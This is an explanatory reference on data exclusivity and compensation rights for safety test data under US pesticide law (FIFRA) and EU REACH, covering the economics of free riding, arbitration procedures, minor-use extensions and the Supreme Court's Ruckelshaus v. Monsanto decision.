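# Data exclusivity and compensation rights as incentives to generate safety data

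## Why might a firm need rights in its own safety tests?

Data exclusivity and data compensation are legal rights that governments grant to firms that pay for the safety tests regulators of pesticides, chemicals and medicines require. Under data exclusivity, which US pesticide law calls exclusive use, a regulator may not rely on one firm's results to approve a competitor's product unless the first firm agrees. Under data compensation, the competitor doesn't need the firm's agreement but must offer to pay. Both rights are meant to make testing worth paying for. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models also pay for safety tests, which raises the question of whether a similar right would make sense for them.

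Suppose a firm makes a weedkiller and pays a laboratory to test whether its active chemical causes cancer. The laboratory doses rats and mice for up to two years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, lists the average price of this study as $2,300,400 (EPA, 2026). The animals develop no more tumours than usual, and the regulator accepts the result. Now a second firm wants to sell the same chemical. A molecule has the same toxic effects whoever makes it, apart from those of any impurities from a different manufacturing process, so the regulator could clear the second firm's product using the first firm's study. The second firm would then be free riding, which means benefiting from a test without sharing its cost. The first firm is usually called the original data submitter, and the second the follow-on applicant.

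Many tests on the same price list are cheap, such as an acute oral toxicity test in rats ($5,700) and a bacterial mutation test ($7,600), but a chronic toxicity study in dogs costs $1,079,900. An older EPA estimate put the total for a new pesticide ingredient at $9,919,000 for use on a food or feed crop and $4,287,000 for indoor residential use, counting tests that the agency only sometimes requires at half their price. Without a duty to pay for existing tests, reusing them would cost another firm almost nothing by comparison. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, an applicant can cite every relevant study in the agency's files by ticking a box on a form and listing the companies to which it has offered payment.

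Economists call safety test results a public good because one firm's use of them doesn't leave less for others. In *Commons Ignorance*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2004) points out that a favourable result does little for a manufacturer until the firm publishes it, and then competitors benefit too. She adds that publication need not make the information less useful to the firm that paid for it. That seems right for a study of air quality, but wrong for sellers of an identical chemical. A follow-on applicant can enter the market without paying for the study and undercut the firm that did, so each firm would rather apply second.

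### Fear of the result

If competitors can free ride on a safety study, a firm might decline to pay for it even when it expects the study to come out well. A firm might also avoid a study that no competitor could use, for the separate reason that the result may hurt the firm itself.

Wagner, building on work by Mary Lyndon, argues that a firm has more to lose than to gain by testing its chemical. A clean result shows only that the chemical did not cause a few kinds of harm in one setting, such as in rats that ate it. But a finding of cancer in animals continues to count against the chemical, however uncertain it is that people would be affected in the same way. Someone who sues a manufacturer over an illness also normally has to prove that the product caused it, and the manufacturer's own research may provide that proof. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*,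 adds that regulators are likely to respond to bad results by demanding more tests or starting long proceedings to restrict sales, while a rival that has never tested its product keeps selling it. Wagner (2008), in *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, argues that testing can therefore become a competitive handicap.

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A.H. Robins, is one of her cases. The company's director of scientific development wrote in a memo that it lacked adequate animal data on long-term safety, and a California court later saw substantial evidence that Robins had consciously decided not to test. A right to stop competitors from relying on its test data probably would not have changed that decision.

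But avoiding safety tests does not always protect a firm from lawsuits. Merrell Dow lost early lawsuits over its morning-sickness drug Bendectin partly because it had done little testing, although later research largely cleared the drug. Wagner's 1997 claim that ignorance is the only rational choice for a manufacturer therefore looks too strong as a general rule. The milder claim that ignorance can protect a firm has lasted better. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) still describes firms that hold off lawsuits by controlling what scientists know about their products.

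*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. Each firm makes a different product, so none can free ride on another's tests. In the model, firms spend less on learning about harm when they must disclose what they find than when they may keep it private.

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and demand equals 10 minus the price minus the harm buyers expect. With no production costs, the firm's maximum profit is 25 if buyers expect no harm, 16 if they expect 2 and 9 if they expect 4.

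- If the firm must disclose, testing brings 25 or 9, an average of 17. Not testing brings 16. The firm would pay at most 1 for the test.
- If the firm may stay silent, buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never tested. When two thirds of firms test, half of the silent ones are hiding a 4, so buyers expect a harm of 3 and a silent firm earns 12.25. Testing now brings 25 or 12.25, and the firm would pay up to about 6.4.

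Even a firm that must disclose its results gains from testing, because it can set a better price once it knows the harm. But the basic model leaves out liability, the largest item in Wagner's account. The freedom to hide a bad result is also hard to reconcile with a data right, since a firm earns that right by giving its study to a regulator.

### Five legal tools

Several kinds of law bear on who may profit from a safety test, and they are easy to mix up.

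| Tool | What the firm that tested gets | What a competitor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | A right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited term, in exchange for publishing how it works | Sell something else, or wait for the patent to expire |
| Trade secret | Protection against theft and breach of confidence, for valuable information that the firm keeps secret | Work out the same facts independently |
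| Exclusive use | A period in which the regulator may not rely on the firm's data for a competitor without permission | Run its own tests, negotiate for permission, or wait |
| Data compensation | A claim to payment from a competitor that relies on the data | Rely on the data at once, after offering to pay |
| Public disclosure | No right at all; outsiders can read the results | Read the results, and rely on them if no other rule prevents it |

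A patent normally protects a chemical or a way of making or using it, but not the toxicity study. Once the patent on a weedkiller expires, anyone may make the chemical, but a new seller still has to satisfy the regulator, so this is when rights in the data start to matter most.

Trade secrecy suits safety data badly because doctors, farmers and other scientists have good reasons to want to read it. The law can still protect a safety study this way, since the standard American definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover one, according to *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations*, a 1986 note in the *Indiana Law Journal*. A right of exclusive use avoids the conflict by limiting competitors' use of a study without keeping it secret. Under US pesticide law, for example, members of the public can obtain a health study on request,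 but a competitor that has read it may still be unable to use it for its own approval.

Exclusive use lets the original data submitter set a price for the use of its data or refuse permission, whereas data compensation only entitles it to payment. Under exclusive use, a follow-on applicant can still repeat the study, so it will not pay much more for permission than the cost of repeating it plus any losses from the delay. If repeating the study is expensive enough to keep the applicant out of the market, the right is worth the extra profit from having one fewer competitor, which can far exceed the cost of the study. The drawback is that a laboratory may dose another few hundred animals to reproduce known results. Data compensation avoids this duplication, but the submitter can no longer refuse permission, and the two firms must agree on a sum or have someone else set it.

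### When does testing pay?

How much a data right can do depends on what else is at stake for the firm. The condition below is this reference's own illustration and comes from no statute or paper. A firm tests if

G + (1 − q)R − C − qL > 0

Here C is the cost of the test, G is the firm's own gain from having it done, R is the reward from the data right, q is the chance of an adverse result, and L is the loss from such a result. The firm earns R only with probability 1 − q because no competitor wants to rely on a study showing that the chemical causes cancer.

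Suppose a test costs $10 million (C = 10), close to the older EPA estimate for a food-crop pesticide. Suppose also that the firm gains $4 million from testing without a data right (G = 4) and that the chance of an adverse result is 20% (q = 0.2). Without the right, the firm would lose $6 million by testing even if an adverse result cost it nothing (L = 0), so it doesn't test. To make testing worthwhile, the value of the right, R, must satisfy 4 + 0.8R − 10 > 0, so the right must be worth more than $7.5 million. If an adverse result would cost the firm $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales (L = 50), the expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, and the right must be worth more than $20 million, twice the price of the test.

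The right has to be worth more for products that the firm already doubts. At q = 0.5, with L still at 50, it would have to be worth more than 62. The public would most like to see these products tested. A data right affects R but does not reduce q or L.

The kind of right matters too. Suppose data compensation splits a study's cost of 10 equally among all the firms that use it. One follow-on applicant would then pay the original data submitter 5, three would pay a total of 7.5, and four would pay a total of 8. It therefore takes four to exceed the threshold of 7.5, and no number of applicants can bring the total to 20 under this formula, because their payments never exceed the study's cost. Other formulas could yield more. The value of exclusive use isn't limited by the study's cost, but it is small if no competitor wants to enter.

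So far G has stood for the modest benefits of a voluntary test, such as early warning of a problem. A pre-market data requirement, which bars a product from sale until the firm has supplied specified test data, makes G much larger because the profit from selling the product now depends on the test. Suppose the product would earn 40 and the regulator will approve it only after a favourable result. The expected profit is 0.8 × 40 = 32, which raises G from 4 to 36. The firm now comes out 16 ahead without any data right, even with L at 50. (L is probably smaller too, since a product that is not yet on sale has no injured customers and no sales to lose.) If the product would earn only 15, G rises to 16 and the firm is still 4 short, so a right worth more than 5 would make the test worthwhile. One would therefore expect the right to matter mainly in small markets. Wagner quotes John Applegate's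 remark that owners of marginally useful pesticide registrations may drop the product when a regulator demands expensive research.

R also depends on the requirement. A competitor will pay for access to a study only if a regulator would otherwise make it produce one, and the 1986 note concedes that the registration requirement may in some cases give exclusivity its only real value. The original data submitter may also earn much less than the 40 in the example if a follow-on applicant can use the study free of charge and cut its prices.

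Some rough evidence suggests that firms produce safety data mostly because they are required to. Wagner reports that a 1984 National Research Council review found enough data for at least a partial health-hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 95% of food additives, against about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Food additives had no exclusive-use period. The large gap is between products that had to have data and those that did not, though the comparison is old and the categories differ in other ways.

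Much of the experience with rights in safety data comes from two laws that require firms to submit data and give them rights in it. One of them, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), bars firms from selling a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. An applicant must support its registration with its own test data or with data that others have submitted. FIFRA gives a firm ten years of exclusive use of the data behind a new active ingredient, the chemical that acts on the pest. It also gives a firm a right to compensation for fifteen years from the date it submits a study.

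REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, requires a firm that makes or imports one tonne or more of a chemical a year to register it and provide information on its hazards. The regulation protects the study summaries in a registration for twelve years, but it also requires firms that register the same chemical to share the results of tests on vertebrate animals and divide the cost.

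## How do exclusive use and compensation work in US pesticide law?

Congress passed FIFRA in 1947, mainly to protect buyers from mislabelled and adulterated pesticides. The original act had no rule on whether the government could use one firm's tests to approve another firm's product. Officials did so anyway, according to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (1986), a law review note.

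Congress addressed this practice in 1972, when it turned FIFRA into a full regulatory statute. One Senate committee wanted to give firms exclusive use of their data with no time limit, while another wanted EPA to use the data freely for any applicant. Congress settled on a compulsory licence, under which EPA could rely on a study without its owner's consent if the follow-on applicant offered "reasonable compensation". EPA would set the sum if the two firms could not agree.

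The licence hardly ever operated. The 1972 act exempted trade secrets and let each firm mark the parts of its file it considered secret. EPA argued that the exemption did not cover studies of safety and effectiveness, but three federal district courts disagreed and adopted a broad definition of a trade secret, which left EPA with very little data to license. There was also litigation over whether the duty to pay applied to studies EPA already held. Congress responded in 1975 by limiting compensation to data submitted after 31 December 1969, a cut-off that is still in the statute.

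The present system grew out of a bargain between two trade associations. The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, which represented the large companies that invent pesticides, asked for twelve years of exclusive use. The Pesticide Formulators Association, which represented small and medium-sized manufacturers and formulators (firms that mix active ingredients into finished products), at first opposed this. Its members were also worried about the rising cost of defensive data, as EPA demanded more and more tests on pesticides already on sale. In a last-minute deal, the formulators accepted ten years of exclusive use, and the inventors agreed to share the cost of defensive data.

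EPA and the Justice Department opposed the deal because of its effect on competition. The Senate's bill had no exclusive use and seven years of compensation, while the House's had five years of exclusive use followed by five of compensation. The committee that reconciled them in 1978 gave data submitters more than either bill had, with ten years of exclusive use for new active ingredients and fifteen years of compensation. The trade-secret exception no longer kept EPA from reusing safety data.

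Senator Patrick Leahy, who sat on that committee, argued that exclusive use would do little harm to competition because it would mostly cover chemicals that firms could patent anyway, and would last for less time than a patent. However, the 1986 note points out that a pesticide usually took 14 to 22 years to develop after its discovery, while a patent then lasted 17, so a firm could use up much of its patent term before the first sale. For such a product, exclusive use could be the main barrier to competitors.

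### Two periods with different starting dates

The rules are now in FIFRA section 3(c)(1)(F) (called section 3(c)(1)(D) in documents from the 1980s), part of the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*. Suppose, for example, that a firm submits its studies of a new active ingredient on 1 September 2018, and that EPA first registers the pesticide on 1 March 2020.

Exclusive use applies only to ingredients that EPA first registered after 30 September 1978. It lasts ten years from the first registration, so in this example it ends on 1 March 2030. It also covers any studies that the firm submits later solely to add a new use, such as spraying another crop, but the end date stays the same. Data submitted for a new crop on 1 March 2027 would therefore get only three years of exclusive use.

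The fifteen years of compensation run separately for each study, and for the 2018 studies they end on 1 September 2033. The time left after exclusive use ends is five years minus the time EPA takes to register the product. Registration took 18 months in this example, so three and a half years remain. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* describes the sequence as ten years of exclusive use and then five of compensation, which is only approximately right. The new-crop study from 2027 has only three years of exclusive use but is compensable until 1 March 2042.

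After both periods end, EPA may use a study to support anyone's application without permission or payment. *Satisfaction of Data Requirements and Protection of Data Submitters' Rights*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), bases the duty to offer payment on the date the follow-on applicant files. An applicant that relies on the 2018 studies must offer to pay for them if it files on 31 August 2033, but not if it files a day later.

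Published studies and studies that a government agency carried out or paid for carry neither exclusive use nor compensation rights, so anyone may cite them. If a company and an agency fund a study together, the company can claim compensation for its own share, provided that the company rather than the agency submits the data. The company cannot get exclusive use because, according to EPA's manual, exclusive use cannot be split into private and public parts as payment can.

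The ten- and fifteen-year periods have not changed recently. The September 2025 version of EPA's manual describes the same rights as the August 2021 edition. The eCFR text of 16 July 2026 shows no amendment to the definition of an exclusive-use study since February 2014.

### Defensive data

EPA can demand new tests on a pesticide that is already on sale by sending the firms concerned a notice called a data call-in. It may do this because testing standards have risen since the original registration or because new information suggests an unexpected risk. No firm gets exclusive use of the resulting defensive data, even if the ten years of exclusive use for the original studies are still running, but the data are compensable for the usual fifteen years. If the firm in the example submits a defensive study on 1 June 2025, it can claim compensation for that study until 1 June 2040.

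The exception was one of the concessions made for the formulators' support in 1978, but it also makes practical sense. EPA sends its demand for data to every registered seller of the pesticide. If each firm had exclusive use of its own results, either they would all have to run the same test, or the first to finish could refuse to let the others use its results.

EPA can require many studies for a single pesticide. *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2005) reports that EPA completed reviews of 13 older pesticides in fiscal year 2003. Firms gave up four of them. For each of the other nine, EPA called for at least 31 product chemistry studies and between 48 and 216 acute toxicity studies, even after grouping similar products so that one set of toxicity tests could cover several.

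FIFRA therefore has a separate procedure for producing defensive data jointly. EPA notifies every registration holder, and each has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to obtain the data. Within that time, two or more holders may agree to run the tests together or share the cost. If, 60 days after telling EPA of their agreement, they have not settled the terms or a way to settle them, any of them can start binding arbitration. A holder that shares the cost may examine the results and rely on them to keep its registration. The group appoints an agent to deal with any later applicant that owes compensation.

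If a registrant does nothing, EPA sends it a notice of intent to suspend its registration. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the firm complies or someone affected asks for a hearing, and EPA must lift it once the firm has complied. So the threat of losing their registrations is mostly what stops existing sellers from free riding on one another. The compensation right matters more for firms that enter the market after the tests are complete.

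Competitors that agree to split costs normally have to worry about antitrust law. Bergeson and Hutton describe the joint-testing provision as a limited exception. But as of 2005 no court had decided how far the exception reached, and lawyers drafted cost-sharing agreements cautiously.

### Extra time for minor uses

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added two rewards for testing pesticides for minor uses. A use counts as minor if US farmers grow the crop on fewer than 300,000 acres, which includes many fruits and vegetables, according to EPA's *Minor Uses and Grower Resources*. A use on a larger crop can also qualify if it offers too little profit to justify registration and if too few effective alternatives exist, the alternatives are riskier, or the pesticide is significant for managing pest resistance or for integrated pest management. Some public health uses, such as mosquito control,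 also qualify.

One of the rewards extends the original exclusive-use period. The firm gets one extra year, up to three, for every three minor uses that EPA registers within seven years of the start of the period. Each use must meet at least one of the same four conditions. In the example, the firm would need nine qualifying uses registered by 1 March 2027 to extend exclusive use from 1 March 2030 to 1 March 2033. When a firm registers a pesticide for a whole group of related crops, each representative crop for which it provides data counts as one use, so a single group can supply several of the nine.

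The firm has to request the extension, and EPA's *PRIA 5 Fee Determination Decision Tree* lists a decision time of twelve months and a fee of $8,299 for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. EPA can shorten or end the extension if the firm drops the minor uses or does not market the product for them.

Extending exclusive use does not change when the compensation period ends. With nine minor uses, the 2018 studies would be compensable for only six months, from 1 March to 1 September 2033. If EPA had taken more than two years to register the pesticide, the studies would go straight from exclusive use to free use.

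The other reward applies to pesticides whose exclusive-use period has ended. A firm that submits data solely to add a new minor use gets ten years of exclusive use of those data, counted from the date of submission. It must claim the right when it applies for the new use, and it loses the right if it voluntarily cancels that use or if the data are later used to support a non-minor use. If the firm in the example submitted such a study on 1 June 2031, it would have exclusive use until 1 June 2041 and could claim compensation for another five years.

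The two rewards probably differ a good deal in value. A ten-year right over data for one minor crop is worth little if no competitor wants to sell a product for that crop. The extension, however, covers all the exclusive-use data for the active ingredient, including the data for its largest crops. A firm that earns most of its money from maize could therefore test its product on nine minor crops, earn almost nothing from them, and still gain three more years without a follow-on competitor in the maize market.

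### What can a follow-on applicant do?

Many pesticide formulators do not have to submit or cite safety data on their active ingredient because they buy it from a registered seller. This exemption applies as long as the seller's registration covers the uses on the formulator's label. The formulator generally still needs data on its own finished product. The exemption makes sense because the seller has already met the data requirements for the ingredient and can recover the cost in its price.

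A firm that makes the ingredient itself, or buys it from an unregistered source, has several options:

- It can submit its own study. This is the only way to meet a requirement with test data during the exclusive-use period if the original data submitter refuses permission and no public study exists.
- It can cite everything in EPA's files that is relevant to its product. This is the cite-all method.
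- It can list the data requirements one by one and choose how to meet each of them. This is the selective method. The applicant might submit its own study for one requirement and cite a competitor's study for another.
- It can claim a data gap, which means that EPA has no valid study from anyone that meets the requirement.

A follow-on applicant that repeats a study can claim compensation for fifteen years from anyone who relies on its version. But the repeated study does not qualify for exclusive use under the main ten-year rule, because that rule covers only data supporting the ingredient's original registration and new uses added to that registration.

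The cite-all method was once compulsory for most applicants, and EPA's *Pesticide Programs; Pesticide Registration and Classification Procedures* (1984) describes how that requirement ended. Under a 1979 rule, even an applicant with a complete set of its own tests had to cite all the relevant data from other firms and offer to pay for them. If any of those data were under exclusive use, the applicant also needed permission to cite them. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc objected that the rule could block a firm that was not relying on anyone else's work. Exclusive use would then have been much stronger than a right over data, because a competitor could no longer have entered the market by repeating the tests.

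In January 1983 a federal court in Washington ruled that EPA could not require applicants to use the cite-all method. A few months later another court, in Monsanto's constitutional case, barred EPA from using any firm's data without that firm's consent. Registration came to what EPA called "a virtual halt" until that June, when the agency adopted an interim procedure that let applicants submit their own studies or cite those they had permission to use. After the Supreme Court's 1984 decision removed the second court's bar, EPA issued the rule that still lets applicants choose between the two methods.

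The choice is largely between speed and cost. With the cite-all method, nobody has to work out which studies the application needs, but the applicant may pay for redundant studies, as the law firm Taft warns in *Think Before You Cite*. The selective method costs less but takes more work, and EPA needs longer to check that nothing is missing. An applicant can also combine the two by citing every study on a particular requirement and choosing individual studies for the rest.

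An applicant that cites a data gap neither tests nor pays, on the principle that a newcomer should not have to supply data that no existing seller has supplied. EPA can register the product on condition that the firm submits or cites the missing data when the agency requires them from existing sellers. A firm cannot use this option to register a new active ingredient or a new pattern of use, and EPA will not approve any product without the data it needs to weigh risks against benefits.

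Applicants once had to write to the companies on EPA's list of data submitters to confirm that a data gap existed. EPA's *Pesticides; Satisfaction of Data Requirements* (2014) ended that procedure. By then the agency had reviewed the older pesticides and listed the studies it held on each, so it could check most claims itself. One commenter complained that data submitters would have to search for decisions that affected them. EPA replied that they would often learn of an application through an offer to pay for some other study, and that they could request the applicant's paperwork after registration. That is a reasonable answer for a company with several studies on file, but a company whose only relevant study was overlooked by an applicant may hear nothing until the competing product is on the market.

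### Offers, arbitration and cancellation

To rely on a compensable study, the follow-on applicant sends the original data submitter an offer to pay. The offer names the proposed product and its active ingredients and includes a proposal to begin negotiations. It does not have to state an amount, and FIFRA has no formula for calculating one, so a firm may commit to paying before it has a clear idea of the price.

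Until 2014, an applicant could offer to pay the original data submitters as late as just before EPA approved its product. Now it must make these offers by the time it applies. Some companies objected that this would start disputes over payment before EPA had settled which studies the applicant needed. EPA answered that Congress had required complete applications, and that early offers would help settle disputes sooner. Early offers also give the original data submitter a chance to object before its competitor's product is on the market.

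If the two firms have not agreed on a sum or a way of setting one within 90 days after the offer is delivered, either may ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a US government agency, to appoint an arbitrator. They split the arbitrator's fee equally. The award is final, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The original data submitter has no deadline for replying to the offer and keeps its right to payment even if it does not reply.

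EPA cannot delay a follow-on applicant's registration while the firms dispute compensation. The applicant can therefore start selling its product months or years before it knows how much it will owe for the data.

Cancellation protects the original data submitter against a competitor that obtains a registration and never pays. If the applicant fails to take part in the arbitration or comply with the award, EPA must deny its application or cancel its registration, after giving it fifteen days to respond. An original data submitter that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to compensation for that application.

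According to its manual, EPA does not look for such failures itself and treats the payment dispute as a matter between the firms. The original data submitter can petition the agency to deny or cancel the registration. It can do so at any time if the competitor made an offer but then failed to reach an agreement, take part in arbitration or pay what it owed. If the complaint is that the competitor never made a required offer or wrongly claimed a data gap, the submitter has one year from the date EPA makes the registration public.

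For the pesticide in the example, what a follow-on applicant needs in order to cite the studies depends on when it applies:

| Application date | 2018 studies, no minor uses | 2018 studies, nine minor uses | Defensive study of 1 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2028 | Permission | Permission | Offer to pay |
| 1 June 2031 | Offer to pay | Permission | Offer to pay |
| 1 June 2033 | Offer to pay | Offer to pay | Offer to pay |
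| 1 June 2034 | Nothing | Nothing | Offer to pay |
| 1 July 2040 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row may be optimistic, because the 1996 act also required EPA to review every pesticide registration on a fifteen-year cycle, and each review can lead to another data call-in. A follow-on applicant in 2040 could rely on the studies from 2018 and 2025 for free but still have to offer to pay for newer ones.

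## What did the Supreme Court decide in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto?

Monsanto, a chemical company based near St. Louis, challenged the 1978 amendments in a federal court in Missouri. It was one of the few firms that invented new active ingredients, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted under FIFRA. It kept the data under tight security because it used them to develop other products and competitors would have liked to do the same. Monsanto argued that EPA would be taking its property if the agency used the data to approve competitors' products or released them to the public. A taking is a government's appropriation of private property, or regulation that amounts to the same thing. The Fifth Amendment allows takings only for a public use and with just compensation.

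The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *Monsanto Co. v. Acting Adm'r, United States EPA* (1983), sided with Monsanto after a trial without a jury. It found that the rules on data reuse "give Monsanto's competitors a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and that this far outweighed any public benefit. It also found the arbitration system arbitrary and vague, because Congress had given arbitrators no guidance on what just compensation meant. The court permanently barred EPA from applying the provisions. *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984) notes that companies had repeatedly brought such challenges, but other federal courts had rejected them.

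The Supreme Court set the ruling aside on 26 June 1984. Justice Blackmun (1984) wrote the Court's opinion in *Ruckelshaus, Administrator, United States Environmental Protection Agency v. Monsanto Co*, which divided the case into four questions: whether the data were property; if so, whether EPA would take that property by using or disclosing the data; whether the taking would be for a public use; and whether the law provided just compensation.

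### Are test data property?

The Constitution does not create property rights, so the Court looked to state law. Missouri treated trade secrets as property, and EPA had agreed that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets. The Court added that trade secrets resemble other property because an owner can transfer them or place them in a trust, and they pass to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. It therefore held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. This limits the protection, because a firm loses a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

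The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* pointed out that without FIFRA, any competitor could copy an unpatented pesticide and sell it without test data. Monsanto's studies could keep competitors out only because Congress had required such studies for registration. On this view, exclusive use and compensation gave Monsanto extra protection against competition and took nothing away. This seems mostly right as economics, but Blackmun did not address this argument. He did reject a related argument, that FIFRA simply overrode state property law. If Congress could do that, he wrote, the Fifth Amendment's protection against takings would have "lost all vitality".

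### The three periods

The Court has no fixed formula for deciding when regulation becomes a taking. It usually weighs the character of the government's action, the economic impact, and the interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what an owner could fairly count on when it invested. A firm's own hopes are not enough. Blackmun found this last factor so strong for some of Monsanto's data that he did not need the other two. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

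| Date of submission | Federal rules at the time | Can later use or disclosure by EPA be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA had no rule on reusing or disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not disclose trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without the owner's consent | Yes, under certain conditions |
| After 30 September 1978 | The present system of exclusive use, compensation and public access | No |

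The Court found no taking of data submitted after the 1978 amendments. Anyone who submitted data then knew how EPA could use and disclose them, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the amended law offered. The Court described submission as a voluntary exchange of data for the economic advantages of a registration. Such an exchange is not a taking if the firm knows the terms and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

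Monsanto objected that these terms were an unconstitutional condition because Congress was making it surrender its property to get a registration. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government sometimes may not require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse them outright. The Court replied that Monsanto had not disputed the government's power to restrict pesticide sales, and could not have done so successfully in an industry with such a long history of regulation and public concern. It also noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. A company that valued the secrecy of its data more than American sales could choose to sell the pesticide only in other countries.

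This choice is "voluntary" only in a weak sense, since a firm that withholds its data loses the whole US market. Monsanto's continued research is also weak evidence of whether the new terms would lead firms to start more or fewer projects. Pesticides took so long to develop that in 1983 the company must still have been working on many projects it had begun before the amendments. Its behaviour does show that it preferred registering on the new terms to leaving the market, which was enough for the Court's purpose.

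The Court misstated the exclusive-use rule when it described those terms. It wrote that Monsanto knew EPA would not use its data for others for ten years "from the date of submission", but under the statute, which the opinion quotes in a footnote, the ten years run from the first registration. For the 2018 studies in the earlier example, the Court's version would end exclusive use in September 2028 instead of March 2030. The same passage also refers to "any data" submitted from October 1978, although only data on new active ingredients qualify. Neither error affected the result.

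For data submitted before October 1972, Monsanto relied instead on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets without legal authorisation. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. Pesticides had long attracted public concern, so a firm should have realised that the government might one day decide to publish the safety data. The Act gave Monsanto even less protection against EPA's internal use of the data, because an official who consults one firm's study while reviewing another firm's application discloses nothing.

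The evidence about what officials did in those years conflicted. Two former heads of the pesticide division testified that they knew of no case where the government had used one firm's data to support another firm's application. But in 1972 the National Agricultural Chemicals Association, the inventors' own trade group, had told a Senate subcommittee that officials did this "as a matter of practice but without statutory authority". The Court wrote that the evidence for reuse "seems overwhelming", though it did not formally overturn the trial court's finding. Even if the government once had a policy against reuse, the trial court had not found that the policy was public or that anyone had promised Monsanto exclusive use.

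The middle period was different because the 1972 amendments, with their exemption for trade secrets, did contain a promise. According to the Court, this "explicit governmental guarantee" gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation. If EPA now used or disclosed such data under the looser rules of 1978, there would be a taking, provided that all of the following were true:

- Monsanto submitted the data between 22 October 1972 and 30 September 1978.
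- The data were trade secrets under Missouri law.
- Monsanto designated them as trade secrets when it submitted them.
- The use or disclosure conflicts with the assurance of confidentiality or exclusive use in the statute of that period.
- Arbitration does not adequately compensate Monsanto for the data's loss of market value.

The Court applied the first condition strictly. In 1975 Congress had extended the 1972 protections to data submitted on or after 1 January 1970. The Court disregarded this extension because constitutional protection depended on what a firm could expect when it submitted the data. A study submitted in 1971 could therefore have had statutory protection for a few years but never constitutional protection.

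The guarantee was perhaps less explicit than the Court suggested. A firm that submitted a toxicity study in 1974 relied on a reading of the exemption that EPA disputed, and the two rulings against the agency that Blackmun cited on this point date from 1978.

### What did Monsanto stand to lose?

A competitor that cites a study does not see it. According to EPA's *Brief for the appellant*, only agency staff look at the data. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own studies for marketing, new products and registration in other countries. The value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, and that advantage disappears once EPA lets a competitor rely on the data.

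In a footnote to the opinion, Blackmun wrote that a company's lost profits cannot be the taking of a trade secret if they result from the disclosure of its product's harmful side effects. If EPA published a study showing that Monsanto's weedkiller had such effects, and farmers stopped buying it, Monsanto would lose money because the product was worth less to its buyers, not because it had lost an edge over competitors. So the Constitution may protect a firm against free riding on its tests, but under this decision trade-secret protection does not help a firm that fears a bad result.

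### Public use and payment

The Supreme Court decided that any taking would be for public use. The trial court had considered the use private because Monsanto's competitors would benefit most directly. The Supreme Court held that a use can be public even if the government passes the property to another private party, as long as the taking has a "conceivable public character". Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research, speed up registration and make it easier for new competitors to enter the market, and the Court considered these aims legitimate.

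Monsanto argued that the provisions would create barriers to entry. The Court told it to take such economic arguments to Congress, because judges only had to decide whether Congress could rationally have believed that the law would promote competition. The decision is therefore not evidence that compulsory sharing works. The Court also let Congress decide how much to disclose to the public, although the trial court had thought that a pesticide's label and EPA's approval gave the public enough information.

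Finally, the Court held that Monsanto could get compensation, so the trial court had been wrong to stop EPA from using the data. The government does not have to pay for property before taking it, and the Tucker Act lets an owner sue the United States for compensation afterwards. Monsanto argued that FIFRA ruled out such a suit, because a data submitter that refuses to take part in arbitration loses its right to compensation. The Court held that this provision only required the submitter to try arbitration before suing.

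Suppose a competitor relies on a 1975 Monsanto study that meets the first four conditions, and the study's market value falls by $5 million as a result. If the arbitrator awards Monsanto $5 million, there has been no taking. If the award is $3 million, Monsanto can sue the government for the other $2 million. Arbitration under FIFRA covers only use by competitors, so if EPA instead released the study to the public, Monsanto would have to seek the whole sum from the government.

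In either case, EPA may use the data. The 1972 act had given Monsanto a right to refuse, but after the decision the company could get only money for breach of that promise. The amount was unclear because the trial court had made no findings on what the data were worth.

### O'Connor's partial dissent

Justice Byron White took no part in the case, and seven of the other eight justices agreed on everything. Justice O'Connor (1984), in her partial dissent in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, disagreed only about data submitted before October 1972. She thought that publishing those data would be a taking, and she would have sent the case back to the trial court for more findings about what Monsanto had expected regarding EPA's internal use of them.

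Her main argument was that the majority had treated two similar promises differently. Before 1972, officials faced criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act for unauthorised disclosure. The 1972 amendments also prohibited disclosure, but set no penalty unless an official intended to defraud. She could not see why this weaker prohibition should create a stronger expectation of confidentiality merely because it appeared in the pesticide statute rather than a general law. She also argued that if heavy regulation made it unreasonable to expect confidentiality before 1972, it should have done so afterwards too, since the amendments increased regulation.

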